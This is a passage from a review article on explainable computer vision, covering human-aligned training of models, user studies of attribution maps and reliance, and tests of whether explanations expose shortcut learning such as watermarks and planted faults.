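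The choice of neurons may have favoured the harmonized networks. The electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players mostly marked the faces of animals. A network that learns to emphasise faces from their maps should predict such neurons better, even if it doesn't resemble the rest of the visual system any more than before. Linsley and colleagues point out that the neurons also responded to other objects, and that the decline among accurate networks appears in recordings from neurons not chosen for faces. But they tested the harmonized networks only on the recordings from face areas, using 28 photographs.

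### Training on similarity judgements

A map shows where people find evidence but not how they relate objects to one another. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained models on similarity judgements instead. In the odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one that fits least well, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair.

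Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained a teacher model to imitate them. They took image vectors x from a large image-text model and learned a linear transformation of them, x′ = Wx + b, from human judgements about 1,854 objects. The teacher then labelled new triplets of ImageNet photographs. For each triplet, a softmax turns the three pairwise similarities into probabilities, which a student network learns to reproduce.

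Suppose the images show a lizard, a dog and a leaf:

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Lizard and leaf | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Dog and leaf | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The teacher would pick the leaf as the odd one out, while the student, which might be relying on texture, would pick the dog. The loss is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. It is about 0.42 here and would be zero if the probabilities matched. A second term keeps the student's weights close to their original values.

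Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model chose the same image as most people. Guessing would score 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of triplet | Original models | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
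| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| One image from another category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broad distinctions, where the weakest original model did hardly better than guessing. The trained models can exceed the human figure because a model that predicts the majority answer well will match it more often than a typical person does. Their uncertainty also became more human-like. For broad distinctions, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5, although the models had not learned from response times.

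The training also improved performance on other tasks. When a classifier received only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Accuracy also improved when the training and test images showed different subgroups of the same class, such as different breeds of dog.

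Learning from a large teacher may produce some of these gains even without human judgements. The evidence that the human data mattered is stronger for similarity. When the trained model and a control without human alignment disagreed, every participant agreed with the trained model more often than with the control.

The harmonizer has been linked to a wider range of human-like traits, including how models recognise partly revealed objects, where adversarial changes fall and how neurons respond. But most of these traits concern where in an image the evidence is, which is what the harmonizer trains models to match. The evidence that similarity training produces human-like judgement is narrower but better controlled, and its practical gains are clearer. The two groups used different tests, so their results don't show how either method would do on the other group's tests. Fel and colleagues expected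 harmonizing to improve predictions of similarity judgements too, but left this for later work.

### Gaze and brain activity favour different models

A model that is human-like in one way may not be in another, even when both tests use the same attribution maps. Christian and colleagues studied captioning models that combined a CNN or ViT encoder with an LSTM or transformer decoder. They also used the models' attention maps to predict brain activity from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed about 1,000 shared photographs in an MRI scanner. For each photograph, a regression predicted activity across the visual system from the 196 attention weights.

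The decoder affected agreement with gaze far more than the encoder did. The encoder had a large effect on how well brain activity was predicted (F = 43.45, where F compares the effect with the variation between people), while the decoder had almost none on average (F = 0.03). CNN encoders predicted brain activity better than ViTs with either decoder.

The effect of the decoder depended on the encoder, however. The transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM with a CNN encoder, but worse with a ViT encoder, so the differences cancelled out in the average. The CNN with an LSTM, which matched gaze best of the four, was therefore not the best predictor of brain activity.

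Attention maps predicted responses in the parietal cortex worst, although Christian and colleagues had expected them to do best there because this region helps to determine which locations deserve attention. In the early visual cortex, a simple map of edge strength did better than the trained models, but the models did better in later regions. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the mismatch with gaze. People in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre and reported whether they had seen each picture before, while those in the gaze experiment looked around freely and described the scene.

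A network's similarity to people can also differ between stages of processing. *MAME* found that networks resembled people in their high-level features but not in low-level processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the best match with people in the last layer of every CNN tested, but in the middle layers of ViTs trained on images with text. Comparing only the last layer could therefore underestimate how human-like these ViTs are.

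### Human-likeness without human maps

Models may not need human importance maps to become more human-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre, reviewing earlier studies, acknowledge that networks' errors became more like people's as the networks became more accurate. Larger models and more data therefore seem to have produced this similarity on their own, even as agreement with human maps and neurons declined.

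Scale has improved other measures less. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the similarity judgements of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These vision-language models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better ordinary vision models, but did clearly worse than the models trained on human judgements.

Another route is to train networks for robustness. Fel linked human-like explanations to networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does, a constraint that requires no human data. In the comparison by Linsley, Feng and Serre, an adversarially trained network also agreed best with ClickMe maps. But in the monkey experiments of Linsley and colleagues, adversarial training did not stop the decline in how well networks predicted neurons' responses. *Monkey upload* takes a more direct approach, training a network to match recordings from macaque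 visual cortex with the aim of making it more robust.

The strongest case against the need for human maps comes from Lu and colleagues, who changed a network's training images. Newborns see blurred images with little contrast or colour, so the researchers degraded the training images heavily at first and then gradually improved them, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the new training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version that most favoured shape reached 0.90, within the human range. Presenting the same levels of degradation in random order worked less well, so the order contributed to the gain. The development of contrast sensitivity mattered most, producing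 a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for the development of sharpness.

Shape bias is a flawed measure, so it is useful to also test whether models can identify shapes hidden in scenes, such as the outline of an animal formed by objects in a landscape. The network with the strongest shape preference identified 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. These vision-language models are old, so the gap may not hold for current ones. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures identified only 14%, although such networks score well on the usual test of shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* suggests that this training may mainly have taught the networks to ignore the background, because it raised shape bias about as much as removing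 the background texture did for ordinary networks.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding the training of image encoders with language also shifted their decisions from texture towards shape. Together, these results show that models can develop a strong preference for shape without human maps. They do not show that these methods also reproduce the harmonizer's results with neurons.

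### When models surpass people

More human-like vision helps researchers who want a model of the brain, but it is not always an improvement for other purposes. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with them may be undesirable in a technical system.

Some networks classify photographs better than people do. In 2022, Fel and colleagues doubted that high ImageNet scores showed networks had surpassed people, because many labels are wrong and networks may exploit shortcuts. Linsley, Feng and Serre later used a version of the ImageNet test that accepts several correct labels per image and includes five people's scores. Four networks beat the human scores. One of them, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the responses of monkey neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

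A network trained on better labels can still learn shortcuts, because an image's background can predict even a correct label. But a cue that people don't use isn't necessarily a shortcut. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that unfamiliar strategies may be valuable in analysing biomedical images. If a texture that radiologists overlook indicates disease, a network trained to match their maps could learn to overlook it too.

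## Whether explanations lead people to trust models when they should

Users usually see only a model's answer and perhaps an explanation, however human-like the model is. The trust claim is that explanations matching human reasoning help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Many studies that seem to support this claim did not measure whether users did so.

### Trust, reliance and joint performance

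Reported trust is how much people say they trust a model, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how people use its answers, and it is appropriate when they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Joint performance is how well the person and the model do the task together. An explanation can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, first without explanations and then with them:

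| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, the user accepts 94 answers instead of 78 and would probably report more trust in the model. Joint performance stays the same, but the user now accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 8.

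The result also depends on how many of the model's answers in the experiment are wrong. If half of the 100 answers were wrong and the user's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from about 74 to 59.

### What user studies have found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications, all of which measured how attribution maps affected people's performance, not just their opinions. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 26 found that maps improved performance, 33 found no effect and 14 found that maps worsened it. These counts overlap because maps can help in one condition of a study and hurt in another. The counts also don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

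Whether maps helped depended most on the task. They often helped when people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer or whether it would be right, and most clearly when people looked for systematic faults. They helped less often when people judged the image, for example by naming a bird species or deciding whether an X-ray showed a disease. People don't need a map to recognise everyday objects, and when they estimate a person's age, they can easily find the wrinkles, but turning them into a number is hard. Maps did help people learn to tell similar species apart when the maps were used as feedback during training.

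Maps usually helped people judge the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only when the prediction was right. This pattern makes sense given what people would do without a map.

People tend to assume that images they find easy are also easy for a model. Most would probably expect a model to label a photo of a boat on a trailer "boat". A map that highlights the trailer's wheels gives them a reason to expect "car" instead. If the model will answer "boat", a map adds little because they already expect that answer.

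When people judge the image, the map directs their attention to part of it. This helps a doctor find a tumour that the model has correctly detected, but if the model reports a tumour in a healthy lung, the map may make a harmless shadow look suspicious. In one medical study that Müller describes, maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led physicians to diagnose it in healthy patients.

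In one exception, maps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same.

Müller also judges that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect, although 18 of the 38 studies that used several versions of maps found differences between them and only 9 found none. The differences were clearest when people saw only the highest-ranked parts of an image and had to name its content, which is not how people normally use maps. Results for other tasks were mixed. One kind of map helped experienced chess players choose a move, but two others made their choices worse. Deliberately distorting the maps usually had little effect on performance.

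### Faulty maps and wrong answers

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether faulty maps make people more cautious. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Some participants also saw a model's guess, and others saw both the guess and a map.

All the guesses came from the same model, but the maps varied by group. One group saw that model's own maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a model trained on photographs altered so that the background brightness revealed the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background. A further group saw maps that highlighted random areas away from the face.

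| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The same, with the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with a map from the faulty model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. The model alone had an average error of 8.5 years. People's error was 8.0 years both when they saw the model's own maps and when the model was given a picture and a name, Pat.

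Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's age guesses were to the model's. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect, in which random maps moved guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's. Some participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong places but followed the model anyway because its ages looked about right. They were not wrong to do so, since the guesses were equally good in every group. The experiment therefore shows that people largely ignored the quality of the maps, but it doesn't show that their trust was misplaced.

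*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people shown an explanation can spot wrong predictions. It ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, with class names hidden so that they could not rely on their own knowledge. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, they believed 70.8% of the right predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

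Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which an explanation inclines people to believe the prediction. However, they had no comparison group without explanations, because such a group would have had nothing to base its judgement on. The maps hardly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but without that comparison the study cannot show that the maps made people more trusting.

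In another task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. Even when the model was wrong, they could identify its prediction 53.6% of the time. The maps were therefore better evidence of what the model had predicted than of whether the prediction was right.

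Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared attribution maps with other kinds of help. They asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject a CNN's labels for everyday images or dog breeds. Everyone saw the model's confidence score. Depending on their group, participants also saw one of two kinds of attribution map, a map made without the classifier that highlights the most striking object, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

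For everyday images, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But in the tests that also included adversarial images, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though one was unrelated to the classifier. The heatmaps may therefore have helped by directing attention to the object, not by explaining the model.

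For dog breeds, people given confidence scores or heatmaps were less accurate than the simple rule (76.5% against 81.1%). Most people don't know the breeds well, and a heatmap that covers the dog's body doesn't help them check the label. Similar training images let them compare the dog with others of the predicted breed and raised accuracy to 82.9%. But on adversarial dog photographs, both heatmaps and example images tended to make people accept the wrong label more often.

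### Maps that people can check

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), published after Müller's literature search, reports a much larger benefit. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects, making 9,600 assessments altogether. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and a model's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a model's score alone or a score and a heatmap.

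The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of workers' accuracy on faulty items and on faultless ones. It prevents workers from scoring well by approving everything when defects are rare. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
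| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

In the factory, heatmaps led workers to follow more of the model's right predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones, without slowing them down. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than that of the model alone, at 95.6%.

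Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the model's correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy improved because they cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays instead of 68%, while detecting the same share of lesions. This fits the pattern in Müller's review, where heatmaps help people judge an image mainly when the model is right, although the factory result is an exception.

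One likely reason is that factory workers could compare any part the heatmap highlighted, such as a connector, with the same part in the picture of the faultless product. Radiologists had no such reference, so a highlighted shadow remained ambiguous. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by removing the reference picture.

Finding a defect also depends largely on knowing where to look, which a map can show. Müller expected maps to help in such tasks but excluded the existing studies of these tasks because they did not separate the effect of the map from that of the model's prediction. The benefit probably depends on accurate maps. In an inspection experiment with simulated maps, which the review also mentions, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no map.

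### Do human-like maps help?

None of these experiments compared a model trained on human importance maps with an ordinary one. The HINT study did, but it measured workers' preferences. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 42 workers maps from the HINT-trained model and the base model for questions that both models had answered correctly. The workers preferred the trained model in 49.9% of cases and the base model in 33.1%, and had no preference in the rest.

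Both models were right every time, so people had no wrong answers to reject and nothing in the answers justified trusting one model more. The training rewarded maps that looked like people's, so it isn't surprising that people preferred them. Shrestha and colleagues later found that training with random maps improved accuracy just as much. A model trained that way would probably have received lower ratings despite being equally accurate.

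More human-like maps could make errors harder to catch. Suppose the base model's map misses the relevant object for 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A user who rejects an answer whenever the map misses the object would catch 40% of the errors. If training lowers these figures to 2% and 5%, the maps would almost always include the object, but the same user would catch only 5% of the errors. A study of appropriate reliance would therefore have to include wrong answers from both models and ask people to accept or reject them.

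In principle, people could recognise right answers more easily by checking how closely a map matches the relevant regions of an image. Ying and colleagues found that models were correct far more often when a faithful map matched those regions closely. However, people do not seem to benefit much from this information. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each map overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object, and correlated this with how often users judged the label correctly. The correlation was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday images, so overlap explained at most about 5% of the variation, and it was between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

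A box drawn around an object is only a rough substitute for a human importance map, and Nguyen and colleagues calculated their correlations only on images the model had classified correctly. Their result therefore shows that better overlap did little to help people accept right answers, but it doesn't show whether poor overlap helps people reject wrong ones. Maps may also carry a further risk, since in one study from Müller's review, well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

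People nevertheless have clear preferences among explanations. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, presents PASTA, a dataset of 633,000 ratings by 24 trained annotators of explanations from 20 methods. Annotators were asked, among other things, whether an explanation matches how they would explain the predicted class and whether it can be trusted overall.

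Annotators preferred attribution maps to explanations that list the concepts behind a prediction. They also rated maps for the CNN ResNet-50 higher than those for a ViT or CLIP. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers developed many of the methods on ResNet-50. The higher ratings don't show that people are better at telling when a ResNet-50 is wrong.

The explanations people prefer may also differ from the ones that help them. In Müller's review, maps did worse than extended maps or other kinds of explanation in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them. The comparison is inexact because the alternatives included example images and combined explanations, and researchers often designed the studies to show the advantages of a new method. Still, the result is a reason not to treat PASTA's ratings as a measure of usefulness.

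Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings. In one application, they used it to choose, for each image, the method whose map should best match a person's own explanation. Selecting maps this way could hide mismatches that would make a user suspicious. They recommend combining the predicted ratings with faithfulness measures, which would reduce this risk if those measures were reliable.

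### Quality scores for written explanations

The same problem arises when a VLM explains its answer in words, especially if the user can't see the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores to help such users, for example blind people who ask about a photograph.

A score called visual fidelity measures how much of an explanation is true of the image, not how faithful the explanation is to the model. GPT-4o turns the details in the explanation into yes/no questions and checks each one against the image. The score is the share it confirms.

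The other score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. After the answer words have been masked, a language model estimates the probability P that the explanation supports each possible answer. For the chosen answer a₀, the score is

P(a₀) / Σⱼ P(aⱼ)

In one example, a VLM concluded that a photograph showed noon, citing a clock on a building and the position of the shadows, but the correct answer was afternoon. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72, "morning" with 0.01 and "dawn" with almost 0. The contrastiveness score was therefore 0.98 / 1.71 ≈ 0.57. GPT-4o confirmed only half of the visual details, so the product of the two scores was about 0.29, which would give a user reason to doubt the explanation even though it sounded convincing.

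He and colleagues tested the scores on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with 30 participants per dataset and condition. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge, adding the product of the scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with explanations alone. The rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and the rate of disbelieving right ones fell by 5.3. These figures exclude cases where participants said they were unsure.

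Unlike the HINT study, this is direct evidence of more appropriate reliance. People did better with the real scores than with random ones, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing a number. The name of the score hardly mattered, since people did nearly as well when the same number appeared as a general confidence score. How well the scores matched the actual chance of a correct answer mattered more, explaining about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy between different scores.

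The improvement therefore seems to come from a second model checking the image, not from a more human-like explanation. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the answer was right might have helped as much, but the user study did not test this. He and colleagues also recruited crowd workers and hid the image from them, leaving extensive tests with blind users to later work.

### Flawed reasoning and AI-written explanations

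People can also miss errors in a VLM's reasoning even when they see the image. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants one picture each, with a description of a social situation and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced a single kind of error into the rest. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

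| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, since the share of participants who reported an error was only 24 percentage points higher for reasoning with omissions than for intact reasoning. They were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six VLMs.

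Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), which Park and colleagues take as a sign that people judge the reasoning by its conclusion. But trust also fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so people also took its quality into account. The correlation doesn't show whether agreement or trust came first, because noticing an error could lower both.

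The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report it in the confident one. Reported trust did not change, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

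Language models can also be used to explain the explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 participants seven explanation charts, each with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average ratings of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and those of trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants with the least experience of explanation tools benefited most.

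Only one of the seven charts was an image heatmap, taken from the Siemens factory study. The accompanying text explained that yellow areas had strongly influenced the model's assessment, but that the map did not show why. It also cited the rise in inspectors' balanced accuracy reported in that study. That figure alone could make people more trusting, even if they understood the heatmap no better than before.

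Truss and colleagues estimate that most of the increase in trust came through better perceived understanding. But the same participants rated both their trust and their understanding, and the study did not test whether they had understood the charts correctly. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so they may have trusted wrong predictions as much as correct ones.

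## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts and other faults

A developer who overlooks a shortcut releases a model that repeats the same mistake wherever the cue is misleading, whereas a user who accepts a wrong answer makes only one mistake. Accuracy tests often miss such faults because the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. According to the detection claim, explanations can reveal these faults before anyone relies on the model.

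### Snow and watermarks

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to see whether LIME would expose the fault. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's appearance.

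They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
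|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, probably because both errors suggested it. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an accidental fault when they compared a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. On some pictures, the CNN's relevance maps marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where a small watermark named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, and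 nobody had noticed.

Editing the pictures confirmed the fault that the maps had suggested. Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the CNN. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

### Finding a shortcut by clustering maps

Inspecting thousands of maps one by one is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to select a varied set of explanations, but did not work out how to apply it to images. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead sorted the maps into groups using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

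SpRAy computes a relevance map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Each nearly separate group gives the matrix that describes these links one eigenvalue close to zero, so the number of such eigenvalues indicates the number of groups. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the jump after the fourth suggests four groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

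SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait images and one in landscape images.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the CNN, which had seemed sound. One group of maps for "aeroplane" highlighted the picture's borders. The CNN accepts only square images, so software had padded the photographs, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the CNN's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

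This is a real discovery of an unsuspected fault, but both shortcuts were easy to find by clustering because they always appeared in about the same place. Water around boats varies in shape and position, so maps that highlight it might not form a clear group. A person still has to decide whether a group shows a fault. Hurdles, for instance, are reasonable evidence for a horse at a riding event but don't help a model recognize one in a field.

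### Planting faults to see which ones maps miss

Cases where an attribution map revealed a fault don't show how often maps miss faults, because undiscovered faults can't be counted. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted faults in classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on them.

To test one fault, they trained a small CNN on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The CNN then sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Maps from 13 of the methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with an ideal map of the background alone, while VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. But those two scored highest when the ideal map also took into account which parts of an empty background each method highlighted. The two methods probably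 marked a few spots in the background instead of all of it.

To test another fault, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map from a CNN that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error. This is understandable, since a map for a dog labelled "bird" can still highlight the dog.

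Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
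| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People most firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels and the one whose top layer had random weights, but mainly because their predictions were wrong. The maps therefore added least where people were most certain. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may differ in tasks where people cannot judge whether the predictions are right.

### Confirming a suspicion or discovering a fault

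In these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

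To check that a classifier relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If 90 of 100 such images switch to the class linked with the cue, the classifier's spurious score is 0.90. They counted a classifier as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as clean if its score was below 0.1.

They then compared maps by structural similarity. The table shows the results for gradient maps and the hospital tag.

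| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier, tagged images: match with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean classifier, tagged images: match with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Images without a tag: match between the two classifiers' maps | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that gradient maps can reveal the tag when the user examines tagged images. But the scores in the second row are almost as high, and higher for dogs, even though the clean classifier doesn't rely on the tag. A developer who saw these maps might suspect a fault that did not exist. Part of the high match may come from the measure, since structural similarity also increases when two maps are blank in the same places.

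The third row covers a developer who has only images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no usable warning. Their numbers are less clear, because they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps of the two classifiers did differ. But a developer would normally have no clean classifier for comparison, and a difference would not point to a tag that is absent from the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

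*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response, disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation do so.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate classifiers for dog breeds on the same five-point scale, after warning half of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw scores from TCAV, which tests whether a concept the user names affects the output, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

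| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad lowered the classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning, but a 3 means that people were undecided, and an undecided tester may still approve the model.

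These results don't contradict the discovery of the watermark, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had maps for the whole dataset, including the pictures with the watermark. If a fifth of the pictures contain a cue, the chance that ten randomly chosen maps include none of them is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. If one picture in a hundred contains it, a developer who inspects 100 randomly chosen maps has a 37% chance of not seeing it. Maps can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but only if the cue is visible and someone examines the images that contain it.

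### Learning to predict a model

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea to test attribution maps with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without seeing any maps.

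Each participant saw only one type of explanation. This avoids a problem in the original husky experiment, where looking a second time could have changed people's answers even without the explanations. One group saw maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without the model, to check whether any map would make people pay more attention.

The first of three tasks repeated the husky-and-wolf problem. The second used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by outline. The third used two species of fox that a ResNet-50 often confused. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so naming the animal correctly would not help. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

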